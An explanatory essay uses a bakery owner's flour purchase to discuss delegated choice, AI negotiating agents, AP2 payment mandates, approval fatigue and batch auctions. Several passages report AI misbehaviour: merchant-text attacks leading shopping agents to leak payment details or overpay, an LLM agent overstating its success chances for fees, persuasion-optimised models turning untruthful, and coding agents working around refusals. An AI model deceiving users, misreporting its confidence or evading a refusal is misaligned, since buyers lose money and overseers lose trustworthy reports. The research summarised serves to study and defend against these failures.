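The theorem assumes that the slow party can see *x* for the contract in front of her. If Rosa cannot, she can still rule out whole types of contract in advance, such as any with a price linked to an index. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies this setting, assuming that she knows how strongly the agent is biased for or against each type. If the options' values are independent, ruling out every type that the agent favours by more than a well-chosen amount gives her at least a third of what the best fixed list of allowed types would.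 But even the best list may give her far less than searching for herself.

In an intermediate case, which is more realistic for a bakery, the agent may misstate *x*, and Rosa can pay to find out the truth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) compares two simple policies. She can set a threshold and inspect the one contract that the agent proposes, or she can ignore the agent and accept the type of contract with the best average without inspecting it. Either policy alone can do arbitrarily badly. But if consulting the agent is free, and she works out in advance which policy has the higher expected value and follows it, she gets at least a third of what the best possible procedure would give her.

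A €500 legal review is clearly worth buying when she expects to save €8,000. If a full review cost €9,000, she would do better to take a standard contract from a familiar mill. (How to check a contract cheaply is a later step.)

### Refusing credibly

Suppose the agent sends Rosa a contract that saves her €3,000 and tells her it has nothing better. She gains €3,000 by giving in. But if the agent expects her to give in, it has no reason to respect her threshold, and she is back to €909. So the agent has to believe that she will refuse even when refusing would cost her money.

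It helps to have another supplier waiting, because the party then loses less by refusing. It also helps if someone else applies the rule, such as an agent who isn't authorized to make exceptions.

She should announce her demand for €8,000 in savings, since an agent cannot aim for a threshold it does not know. She should not tell the supplier that she pays €500 a tonne now, because that is her limit, the price at which she would be indifferent to a deal. Savings of €8,000 would leave her much better off than that, so announcing the demand does not reveal her limit.

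In the model, only the slow party can commit. If the supplier has already bound its agent never to sell below €490, as in the earlier example, a threshold of €8,000 rules out a deal. A very strict threshold can also prevent a deal. With a surplus of €10,000, a demand for €9,950 leaves the supplier €50. In theory that is enough to make its owners sign, but people turned down such offers in many of the bargaining experiments, and the owners might too.

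### Offers that look better than they are

Rosa will sometimes misjudge a contract, and a large search makes those mistakes more expensive. Suppose a thousand contracts would each save her exactly €5,000, and her estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of €1,000. The contract that looks best to her would appear to save about €8,240 on average. It passes her threshold although it is no better than the rest. With ten contracts, the best-looking one would appear to save about €6,540.

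This can happen even with an honest agent that ranks drafts by what Rosa seems to like, because the contracts she overestimates most end up near the top of the ranking. An agent working for the supplier can do it on purpose by looking for drafts that appear to save her a lot but actually save her little.

She can address this by adding a safety margin to the threshold before comparing it with her estimate. Suppose she wants to be at least 95% sure that she accepts no contract truly worth less than €8,000.

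- With ten drafts, the margin has to be about 2.6 times her typical error.
- With a thousand drafts, it has to be about 3.9 times her typical error.

If her estimates are typically off by €1,000, the second margin is €3,900, and hardly any contract could pass. If she reads carefully and reduces her typical error to €200, the margin is €780, so she accepts estimated savings of €8,780 or more. The margin grows slowly with the number of drafts but in direct proportion to her error, so she has more to gain from reading one contract well than from working out exactly how many drafts were searched.

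These figures assume that Rosa's mistakes are random. If she always overlooks renewal clauses, the agent can put one in every draft, and a margin based on her typical error will not protect her. She would need a margin as large as the most a missed clause could cost her, or a rule of signing only a standard form she already understands.

### When the agent must propose on the spot

So far the agent could review all its drafts before choosing one. Some offers don't wait, such as a shipload of wheat that another buyer may take within the hour. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that must propose or discard each option before it sees the next. In the worst case, the slow party's guarantee falls from one half of what she could get by searching herself to the order of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options. With a hundred shiploads, that is a few per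 cent at most.

The reason is that the agent waits too long. One of their examples, with the numbers turned into thousands of euros, shows how:

| | Rosa saves | Supplier earns | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, ordinary lot | €1,000 | €3,000 | 75% |
| Monday, good lot | €8,000 | €3,000 | 25% |
| Tuesday, ordinary lot | €4,000 | €2,000 | 75% |
| Tuesday, lucrative lot | €4,000 | €16,000 | 25% |

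If Rosa chose for herself, she would take a good lot on Monday and otherwise wait for Tuesday, for an average of €5,000. If she tells the agent that she accepts any lot worth €4,000 or more, the agent passes up even the good Monday lot, because waiting earns the supplier €5,500 on average. Rosa then always gets €4,000. Her best rule is to accept the good lot on Monday and only the ordinary lot on Tuesday, which gives her €4,250. She has to refuse the lot that is lucrative for the supplier so that the agent doesn't hold out for it, even though that lot saves her as much as the ordinary one. She can do this only if she can see what the supplier earns.

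The problem gets much worse when there are many rounds and enormous differences in what the agent stands to gain. If she accepts late offers, the agent skips the early ones, but refusing late offers means losing any good ones. She can always secure a share of 1/*n* by accepting offers in only one chosen round, and in the worst case no rule does substantially better.

Braun and colleagues also found conditions that reduce the loss. If the agent can see *k* rounds ahead or propose *k* options, the guarantee rises to the order of *k*/*n*. The loss is also much smaller when the agent's best and worst outcomes are not too far apart and the slow party can observe them. For an ordinary flour contract, Rosa can avoid the problem because a draft does not expire overnight. She should ask the supplier to keep its drafts available until the agent has finished searching.

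### Letting suppliers compete

A second supplier can help Rosa as much as a good threshold. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies a setting where several agents each propose one candidate. The slow party takes the proposal that is best for her, and the losers get nothing. If the agents know each other's candidates, what she receives is worth on average at least as much to her as the second-best agent's best candidate, because the strongest agent has to match that candidate to be sure of winning. She doesn't need to set a threshold or know the distribution.

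For two flour suppliers with ten drafts each, this guarantee is €8,658 a year. With one supplier and no rule, she expected €909. If she could read all twenty drafts herself, she would expect €9,524.

The guarantee is weak if one supplier is far better than the rest. If the second-best mill can save her at most €1,000, competition alone guarantees her no more than that, so she should also keep a threshold.

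It can also collapse if the suppliers cannot see what their rivals have. Each may then offer a contract that is very profitable for itself and poor for Rosa, accepting a small chance of winning. In the worst case for two suppliers with a thousand candidates each, no rule that ignores the distribution can keep her loss below about 98% of the maximum saving. An open auction should help, because each supplier sees the best offer so far and can improve on it. If she knows the distribution, she can expect to do better even with sealed offers. Hajiaghayi and Shin report a 2025 result by Bechtel and Dughmi in which the slow party's share approaches 100% as the number of similar agents grows.

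### Competing AI advisers

Rosa might also ask AI models for advice about flour contracts, but the companies behind those models have interests of their own. She may gain very little from a single adviser. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) considers a user who must answer a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each clause of a contract is harmless, and an adviser who wants as many "yes" answers as possible. If Rosa would get six out of ten right on her own, advice designed to serve the adviser's goal can raise her average to eight at most. If the correct answers are independent of each other, the advice cannot raise her average at all.

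Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that several biased advisers can be as good as one unbiased adviser. Suppose three mills each sponsor one adviser. Each adviser's goal is Rosa's saving plus the same fixed bonus if she buys from its own mill. She buys from exactly one mill, so the total bonus is the same whichever she chooses, and the average of the three goals ranks her options exactly as she does.

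Rosa tries all three advisers and keeps the one that serves her best. They cannot settle into a situation where she does worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. If they did, any of them could switch to perfectly aligned advice and win her business. If none wants to switch, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one, so the present outcome must also score at least as well on the weighted average of their goals. But that average is Rosa's own goal, and she likes the present outcome less, which is a contradiction. When the weighted average matches her goal only approximately, her loss is at most twice the mismatch.

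The condition fails on price, the issue that matters most in a sale. If all three mills gain from higher flour prices, no weighting of their goals cancels that shared interest. She would need an adviser whose sponsor gains from lower prices, such as a buyers' cooperative.

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model rate films under 100 variations of a prompt. The best weighted combination of these versions matched average human ratings with roughly 75% less error than the best single version. In separate small simulations of the game, going from one provider to two usually helped the user significantly. But the theory assumes that users interpret advice perfectly and that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute.

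Whether providers can tailor their models to each user also matters. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals. If providers can offer each user a separate model, a similar guarantee holds for everyone. If each provider must offer one public model, the advice can be useless to all users in equilibrium, because a provider withholds information from everyone to avoid helping some of them.

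In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a more worrying effect of competition. When they optimised language models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media, the models became more misaligned, even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The two results are compatible because Collina and colleagues' users choose the adviser that serves them best, whereas an audience can reward whatever sounds good. Rosa should therefore compare the competing contracts on their full annual cost and ignore the sales pitch.

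## Appointing an agent and limiting what it may sign

Rosa can apply her €8,000 rule herself or appoint an AI agent to apply it. The agent would make up for much of her slowness. It could withdraw her standing offer within a second of the harvest report, read all thousand drafts if the supplier sends them, and ask twenty other mills for quotes in the same minute.

But then she has a second party to judge. Her agent might misunderstand what she wants, bargain badly, believe whatever the supplier's agent tells it, or favour the company that provided it. She cannot check it by reading everything it reads, since she appointed it to avoid that work. So she has to decide in advance what it may sign and which questions it must refer to her.

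The supplier might also refuse to deal with her agent. Kern (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* that a seller can restrict an agent's access to prices and offers, which leaves the buyer at a disadvantage however good the software is. The piece draws on an interview with the head of CarEdge, which sells negotiation tools to car buyers and so has a stake in the question. Rosa should ask the supplier about this before she pays for an agent.

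### How a payment protocol records consent

When an agent buys something, the merchant and the bank need evidence that the customer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this agreement in mandates. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant that the customer authorised the purchase. A payment mandate shows that she authorised the payment, and is mainly for the "credential provider", the wallet or bank that holds her payment details.

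Suppose Rosa wants a trial order of two tonnes of flour for €840. If she is present, the purchase goes roughly as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. Her agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the finished checkout, which fixes the goods and the price.
2. The agent chooses a payment method and drafts both mandates.
3. A "trusted surface" shows Rosa the drafts. This is a screen that runs on ordinary software, with no language model in it.
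4. She confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the surface signs the mandates. Both contain a code computed from the merchant's checkout, so nobody can reuse her signature for a different cart.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the cart and takes the payment. Both sides of the transaction send back signed receipts, which Rosa can use as evidence in a dispute.

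If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs limits instead of a finished cart:

1. On the same kind of screen, Rosa signs "open" mandates that list her limits. They name her agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its own key and sends them along with Rosa's open ones.
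4. The credential provider tests the payment against her payment limits, and the merchant tests the checkout against her purchase limits.
5. If everything passes, the payment goes through. If one of them cannot check a limit, it can return an error that brings Rosa back to approve the cart herself.

In the fourth step, the merchant checks some of the limits meant to protect Rosa from the merchant. A dishonest merchant could skip that check, although the signed mandate would then be evidence against it. Rosa should therefore put her most important limit, the price, in the payment mandate, which the credential provider checks.

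AP2 leaves catalogues and carts to a separate shopping protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). In UCP, signed mandates are an optional extension. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that the extension is active only if both the business and the platform running the agent support it. When it is active, the platform's signature covers the business's signature on the terms, so neither can change them unnoticed. Rosa should check that both support it, because otherwise her agent's purchases through UCP will lack this signed record of her consent.

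### What a valid signature does not prove

A signed mandate can show that Rosa authorised a purchase and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that her agent chose well. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It relies on the signed limits to cap the damage.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested what a dishonest merchant can achieve using only the text of its listings. On the Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, one attack made the agent fetch another user's payment details in 90% of trials. A second produced a cart that didn't match what the user had seen in 56% of trials. The third used a single factual claim about stock or a product's lineage, which led the agent to choose a more expensive item in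 73.3% of trials. This third attack contains no instruction that a model could learn to refuse, and the resulting cart passes every check.

The false claim worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models in the study, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. Louck and colleagues also built a defence that blocks the first two attacks without false alarms. It cannot block the third, so it prompts the user to confirm any spending she has not authorised. A stated budget makes those extra confirmations unnecessary.

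Rosa can still lose money when her agent stays within budget. Suppose a mill sells suitable flour at €405 a tonne, but its agent falsely tells Rosa's agent that this flour is sold out until March. Her agent buys the €419 flour instead. The price is within a €420 limit, but the lie costs her €1,400 a year.

A mandate with no limits gives no protection. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, which handles purchases with the user present, leaves the list of limits empty.

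No one knows how often such attacks happen in real trade. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to examine.

### A mandate for the flour contract

Rosa's mandate could read as follows:

> The agent may sign one flour contract for Rosa's bakeries, with a mill on the attached list. The price for 100 tonnes must be at most €42,000 a year, including delivery and all fees. The contract must last at most twelve months and must not renew automatically. Rosa must be able to leave at any time with 30 days' notice, for a fee of at most €500. The mill must deliver at most two tonnes at a time. All other terms must match the attached standard form word for word. The agent refers any difference to Rosa and does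 not sign until she answers. This mandate ends on 30 June or when the agent signs a contract, whichever comes first.

The first condition is her minimum saving of €8,000, stated as a maximum cost. "Saves at least €8,000 on her current €50,000" would mean the same, but a supplier who saw it would learn what she pays now.

The exit clause limits what a bad contract can cost her. If the flour is unusable, she pays for at most about a month's supply (€3,500) plus the €500 fee. The fifth condition deals with risks she has not thought of. In the earlier example, the agent would have referred the clause that made her liable for product recalls to her, because it is not in the standard form. If she is on holiday and doesn't answer, the agent doesn't sign.

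AP2 can express only part of this. Its *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, including limits on the amount, the payee and the dates.

| Rosa's condition | Closest AP2 payment limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of at most €42,000 | A budget of €42,000 | Costs she pays to anyone else |
| Term of at most twelve months | Twelve monthly payments | A three-year contract would still bind her after the payments stop |
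| Mill on her list | Allowed payees | Nothing important |
| Exit with 30 days' notice | None | The whole condition |

Developers can add new kinds of limit, so someone could write one for exit clauses by defining its name, data format and checking procedure. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, software that does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and the purchase can then go back to the user for direct approval. A supplier with outdated software therefore could not complete the deal by ignoring Rosa's exit clause.

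### How often the agent should ask

Rosa could tell her agent to ask before every change to a draft. The best evidence on how people respond to such requests comes from coding agents. Claude Code used to ask programmers by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and they approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that the programmers were careless. Suppose there are 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A perfectly careful programmer approves 990 and stops all ten dangerous ones. A programmer who never looks and refuses 3% at random approves 970 and stops, on average, 0.3 of the ten. Both approve nearly everything, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how well they are protected. A better measure is how often they refuse the requests they should refuse.

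Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making that check the default in its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than Rosa would about her bakery. But the decline during a session looks like fatigue or habit, and she would be prone to both.

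Something similar happens over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents may have started writing better code, though their submissions did not get smaller. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. An agent that learned from Rosa's past approvals might therefore treat approvals she gave because she was tired as signs of trust.

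*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how sending a reviewer more requests can let more dangerous actions through. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of requests, called her capacity, and each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If Rosa's capacity is ten, she has a 60% chance of catching a bad clause in the thirtieth request and a 20% chance in the fiftieth. With a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the agent referred every action, compared with 42% when it referred only the riskiest 64%. The fatigue curve is an assumption, so the exact figures mean little for a real person.

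A supplier could exploit this by proposing fifty harmless changes and then a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, that trick worked 40% of the time against a guard that referred nearly everything. Rosa's agent should therefore collect all the changes to a draft and send them to her together, with the most expensive first.

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but 3% of its individual requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents, such as Devin, already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. Rosa could make two fixed decisions, one on the mandate and one on a summary of the final contract, and otherwise hear only about exceptions.

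She can decide which exceptions deserve a question by comparing the loss each question would prevent with the cost of her time. Suppose half an hour of her time is worth €30 and she spots half of the bad clauses she reads.

- An unfamiliar liability clause has a 5% chance of costing her €4,000. Asking her prevents an average loss of 0.05 × €4,000 × 0.5 = €100, so the agent should ask.
- A new delivery window has a 1% chance of costing her €500. Asking prevents an average loss of €2.50, so the agent should not ask, and she should add acceptable delivery windows to the standard form.

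Each question also makes her a little less careful with the next, so a question is not worth asking if its benefit barely justifies the time it takes her.

The wording of approval requests matters as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that agents did to people's files. In 80 of them, users had switched off approval requests, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do. Similarly, "Approve the change to clause 14?" doesn't tell Rosa what the change would mean for her. She could make an informed decision if the request said, "The mill wants 90 days' notice instead of 30, which could cost you €7,000 more if the flour is bad."

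Refusing a clause may not be enough, because coding agents often look for another way to do what a user has just refused. The mandate should specify that a clause Rosa has rejected stays rejected, however the supplier rewords it.

### How wary to be of the other agent

Anthropic has been working on similar questions. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company was asking law firms how lawyers push for a client while still respecting a fair outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of that report, says Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it can be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and rules, much like Rosa's mandate. 凤凰网 describes these plans as "negotiation norms" between models. Both accounts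 rest on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't publicly known what rules, if any, it will adopt.

Rosa can set her own rule for when her agent should doubt a supplier's claims. An agent that believes everything would lose €1,400 to the lie about the sold-out flour, but too much doubt would make it waste a day chasing €405 flour that really is sold out. Her agent could check any claim that would change its choice by more than €200 a year, using a source the supplier does not control or a written guarantee. It should ignore any instructions in the supplier's messages and report them to her.

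Someone appointing an agent may not need to tell it to be ruthless. Colliander reports that among the 201 agents in Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, the ruthless ones scored only 0.02 higher than the cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the norm of fairness left the agents' owners slightly worse off, at least among colleagues trading books.

### Whose agent it is

Even an agent that follows its mandate exactly can be disloyal. Suppose two mills meet all of Rosa's conditions. One charges €418 a tonne and pays a commission to the platform that supplies her agent, and the other charges €408. If the agent signs with the first mill, it stays within its mandate, but Rosa pays €1,000 a year more than she would have paid the second.

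Such an agent also handles a lot of private information. In *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, an October 2026 Consumer Federation of America post, Ben Winters calls AI agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", meaning prices based on what a seller knows about each customer. An agent with access to Rosa's accounts can see exactly what she pays for flour now. If its platform also works for flour mills, she has to trust the platform to keep that information from them.

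AP2 allows two ways of vouching for a user's consent. In the first, an outside issuer that the merchant trusts, such as her bank, gives her a credential for signing mandates. In the second, the company that supplies the agent shows her the mandate on its own screen and signs it with its own key. The second is simpler, but one company then controls the agent, the screen and the signature. AP2 requires that company to keep the key out of the agent's reach. This protects Rosa from a faulty agent but not from a dishonest company, and neither arrangement prevents commissions.

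Human representatives often have legal duties to their clients. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers note that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A duty of loyalty would have to bind the company behind the agent, because software cannot pay damages. Anthropic said in April 2026 that there was not yet a legal and policy framework for agents that make deals on people's behalf.

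Rosa can get some of this protection by contract. The provider could promise to take no money from flour mills, to share none of her data with them and to give her a log of every offer the agent receives. In the example above, the log would show the €408 offer the agent passed over. She can also test the agent's understanding herself by ranking five sample contracts and comparing her ranking with the agent's. If the two rankings order several pairs differently, her brief has probably left something out.

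### An agent that overstates its chances

Rosa must also decide which jobs to give the agent, and it may have a reason to mislead her about how well it will do. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem. For each task, a user can do the work herself and be certain of success, or pay an agent a smaller amount and risk failure. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. It earns its fee whenever she hires it, even if it fails.

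Say a finished negotiation is worth €2,000 to Rosa, the time to negotiate it herself would cost her €600, and the agent charges €200. She gains €1,400 by negotiating herself. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, hiring it gives her *p* × €2,000 − €200 on average, which is better only if *p* is above 80%.

Some agents in the model always report honestly, while others report whatever earns them the most in fees. If Rosa believes that every report is honest, she puts it down to bad luck when an agent claims a high chance of success and then fails. The agent is not penalised for a false claim, so it has a reason to make one. Honest reporting therefore cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. An agent that cares about future work may bluff less, because it can lose her trust if it fails repeatedly. The model also has equilibria in which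 an agent sometimes hides a high chance of success, but only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that any false report had to come from the incentives. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

It also exaggerated when judging its own chances on multiple-choice maths questions. It was overconfident by 10 percentage points on average outside the game, and the game's incentives raised that to 19. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it. With a threshold of 80%, Rosa would be right to hire an agent with the first accuracy rate and wrong to hire one with the second, though both would report at least 90% confidence.

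Using the rates from the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed the agent's reports would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the agent misreports would recover less than a third of that loss, because its reports no longer separate good tasks from bad ones. The calculations modeled the user as a mathematical rule, and a real person might grow suspicious sooner or later than that.

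For this reason, Rosa's mandate requires the agent to refer clauses to her based on their content, no matter how confident it is that they are harmless. She should choose which jobs to delegate based more on the agent's results in practice negotiations than on its own estimate.

She could also charge the agent a penalty when it fails. If she only paid a fee for success, the agent would still gain by taking every job, because software can attempt one at almost no expense. For it to turn down jobs with less than an 80% chance of success, the penalty must be four times the fee. With a €100 fee and a €400 penalty, a job with an 80% chance earns the agent 0.8 × €100 − 0.2 × €400 = €0 on average, and any job with a lower chance loses it money. If no provider accepts a penalty, she can test the agent on one small order first.

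## Removing the reward for speed with batches, delays and deadlines

Rosa's new agent can react to a harvest report within a second, but so can the suppliers' agents. Suppose she posts an offer on a trading platform to buy 100 tonnes of flour at €500 a tonne, and nine suppliers are watching it. A report comes out and the going price drops to €470. Her agent sends a message to withdraw the offer at the same moment as the nine suppliers' agents send messages to accept it. The platform handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten agents are equally fast, her message has one chance in ten of arriving first. Nine times out of ten she overpays by €3,000, so the report costs her €2,700 on average.

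Buying a faster agent would help her only until the suppliers bought faster ones too. She would do better to trade under rules that give no advantage to whoever acts first.

### Where the profit comes from

Rosa's offer had become a stale quote, an offer that news has made out of date. On stock exchanges, most stale quotes come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and make their money from the gap between the two prices, called the spread.

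In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim blame the design of exchanges for latency arbitrage. Because exchanges process messages one by one, a trader can profit from news that everyone receives at the same time, whereas traders usually profit from information that others don't have. If *N* equally fast firms react to the news, with the market maker trying to withdraw its offer and the rest trying to accept it, the market maker loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of the races.

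Market makers recover these losses by widening the spread, so ordinary investors pay for the race. If Rosa expects a 10% chance of such a report while her offer stands, her average loss is €270, and she would likewise have to offer about €2.70 a tonne less to recover it.

Competition to trade faster doesn't eliminate the profit from being first. "The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" examines two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moves, the other lags briefly, and a quick trader can profit from the difference. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per trade hardly changed. The paper estimates that this one type of trade is worth about $75 million a year. In 2010 a company finished a new cable between the two cities at an estimated cost of $300 million.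 It cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links had made it obsolete by 2013.

### How a batch auction works

Their remedy is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which work like this:

1. The exchange collects sealed orders for a fixed interval. Until it ends, traders can change or withdraw their orders.
2. The exchange adds up how much buyers want and how much sellers offer at each price, and finds the price at which the two amounts match.
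3. Everyone who trades gets that price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, those left over from earlier intervals go first, and orders from the same interval share the rest in proportion to their size, whenever they arrived.
4. The exchange publishes the result, and unfilled orders wait for the next auction.

Suppose the flour platform settles all offers at 5 p.m. and the harvest report comes out at 11 a.m. Rosa has six hours to withdraw or lower her offer. If she is on a plane and does nothing, her offer to buy at €500 stays open when flour is worth €470, and nine suppliers want the sale. They undercut one another until the price is close to €470, so she pays roughly the going price although she never saw the news.

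That second protection depends on competition. If only one supplier knows about her offer, it can ask for €500 and get it.

The interval also has to be long compared with the difference in reaction times. If Rosa needs four hours to notice a report and respond, she can't act on news that arrives in the last four hours before settlement. Those four hours are 2.4% of a weekly interval and 17% of a daily one, and with hourly settlement she can never respond in time. Trading firms' reaction times differ by less than a thousandth of a second, so Budish and his co-authors judged in 2014 that half a second would be ample. An auction every half second would stop a race between machines, but a person trading in it would have to rely entirely on competition between the other traders.

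### What the race costs investors

For a long time nobody could measure latency arbitrage across a whole market, because ordinary trading records leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this by using the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for the 350 largest British shares, about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. This traffic shows which traders were too slow, because it includes the failure notices the exchange sends when a trader tries to accept an offer that has already gone or to withdraw one that somebody has already accepted.

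The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same side of the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. For the hundred largest shares they found that:

- each share had 537 races a day, about one a minute;
- the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second;
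- a share's races took up 0.043 seconds of the day in total but accounted for 22% of its trading volume;
- the average race was worth about £2 to the winner.

Six firms won 82% of the races. Messages arrived so close together that in about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers let a later message beat the one that arrived first.

The profits came to about half a basis point of the value traded, or roughly 50 cents on a €10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors. They estimate the total at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). For this global figure, they assume that the pattern they found in London holds elsewhere, and they leave out bonds, currencies and futures.

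On Rosa's €50,000 purchase, half a basis point would be €2.50. She stands to lose over a thousand times as much from one harvest report, because her offer stays open for days, while a market maker can update its offers many times a second. So although the London data show that the mechanism is common, she cannot use them to estimate her own losses.

### Evidence on batches from Taiwan

The Taiwan Stock Exchange settled trades in batches every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest shares with similar ones in South Korea. After the switch, the cost to market makers of trading against people with better or faster information rose by 36.4%, as the theory predicts. Their other costs and profits combined fell by 10.9%. Overall, trading became 5.1% more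 expensive for investors. In shares traded less often, the two effects cancelled out. The switch came just as the pandemic began, and the comparison with South Korea can only partly correct for that.

Trading volume also rose, which helps explain why exchanges rarely choose batches. They earn fees on volume, and every successful snipe is a trade.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) concludes that moving to continuous trading narrows spreads and makes prices more stable, whereas Indriawan and colleagues found that quoted spreads widened by 13.3%. Their result deserves more weight because they used a control group, and because Citadel Securities is a large market maker with a stake in the answer.

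Batches can also be too slow. Between 2010 and 2014, Taiwan shortened the interval between its call auctions in four steps from 25 seconds to 5, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market worked better as a result. *On frequent batch auctions for stocks* compares auctions of different lengths using the same stream of orders. One-second batches produced nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, while one-minute batches made crashes much less severe. But the comparison keeps the orders fixed, and real traders would probably change theirs if the rules changed.

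A CFA Institute (2014) blog post objected that, because the same share trades on many exchanges, every exchange would have to switch to batches and synchronise them. Budish replied that a single exchange could end latency arbitrage in its own trading, even if the practice continued elsewhere. If he is right, Rosa can collect flour offers in a batch without waiting for the rest of the flour trade to do the same.

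### Delays, and whom they protect

Most exchanges that wanted to slow trading have tried a simpler method, a speed bump that briefly holds messages before processing them. The American exchange IEX delays all orders to buy or sell, according to CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020). An equal delay doesn't change who arrives first, so it cannot by itself help a slower trader withdraw an outdated quote in time. IEX's delay helps mainly with offers whose price follows the wider market, because the exchange can update those itself while incoming orders wait.

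Cboe, another exchange operator, proposed a one-sided version in 2019. Its EDGA exchange would have delayed orders seeking an immediate trade by up to four milliseconds, while letting market makers change their standing offers at once. The American regulator, the SEC, rejected the proposal. Its *Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) says that an exchange's rules may not discriminate unfairly between traders, and that Cboe had not shown that its proposal met this standard. Opponents included Citadel Securities, the asset manager BlackRock, and industry groups for mutual funds and high-frequency traders, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump*.

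Canada's TSX Alpha introduced a one-sided delay in 2015, which varied randomly between one and three milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that it mostly helped the fastest market makers. While an incoming order sat in the delay, they could watch trades on other exchanges and withdraw their offers if the price was about to move against them. Their profits rose at the expense of slower market makers and of the market as a whole. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that trading costs across the market had changed. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence on speed bumps mixed. TSX later replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond, so that brokers could time their orders to reach every exchange at once.

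Nasdaq offers a delay that applies only to traders who choose it. In September 2017 it introduced a type of order that, according to the research firm Greenwich Associates, initially had to wait half a second and could then trade only with other orders of the same type. A patient investor could use it to avoid the snipers.

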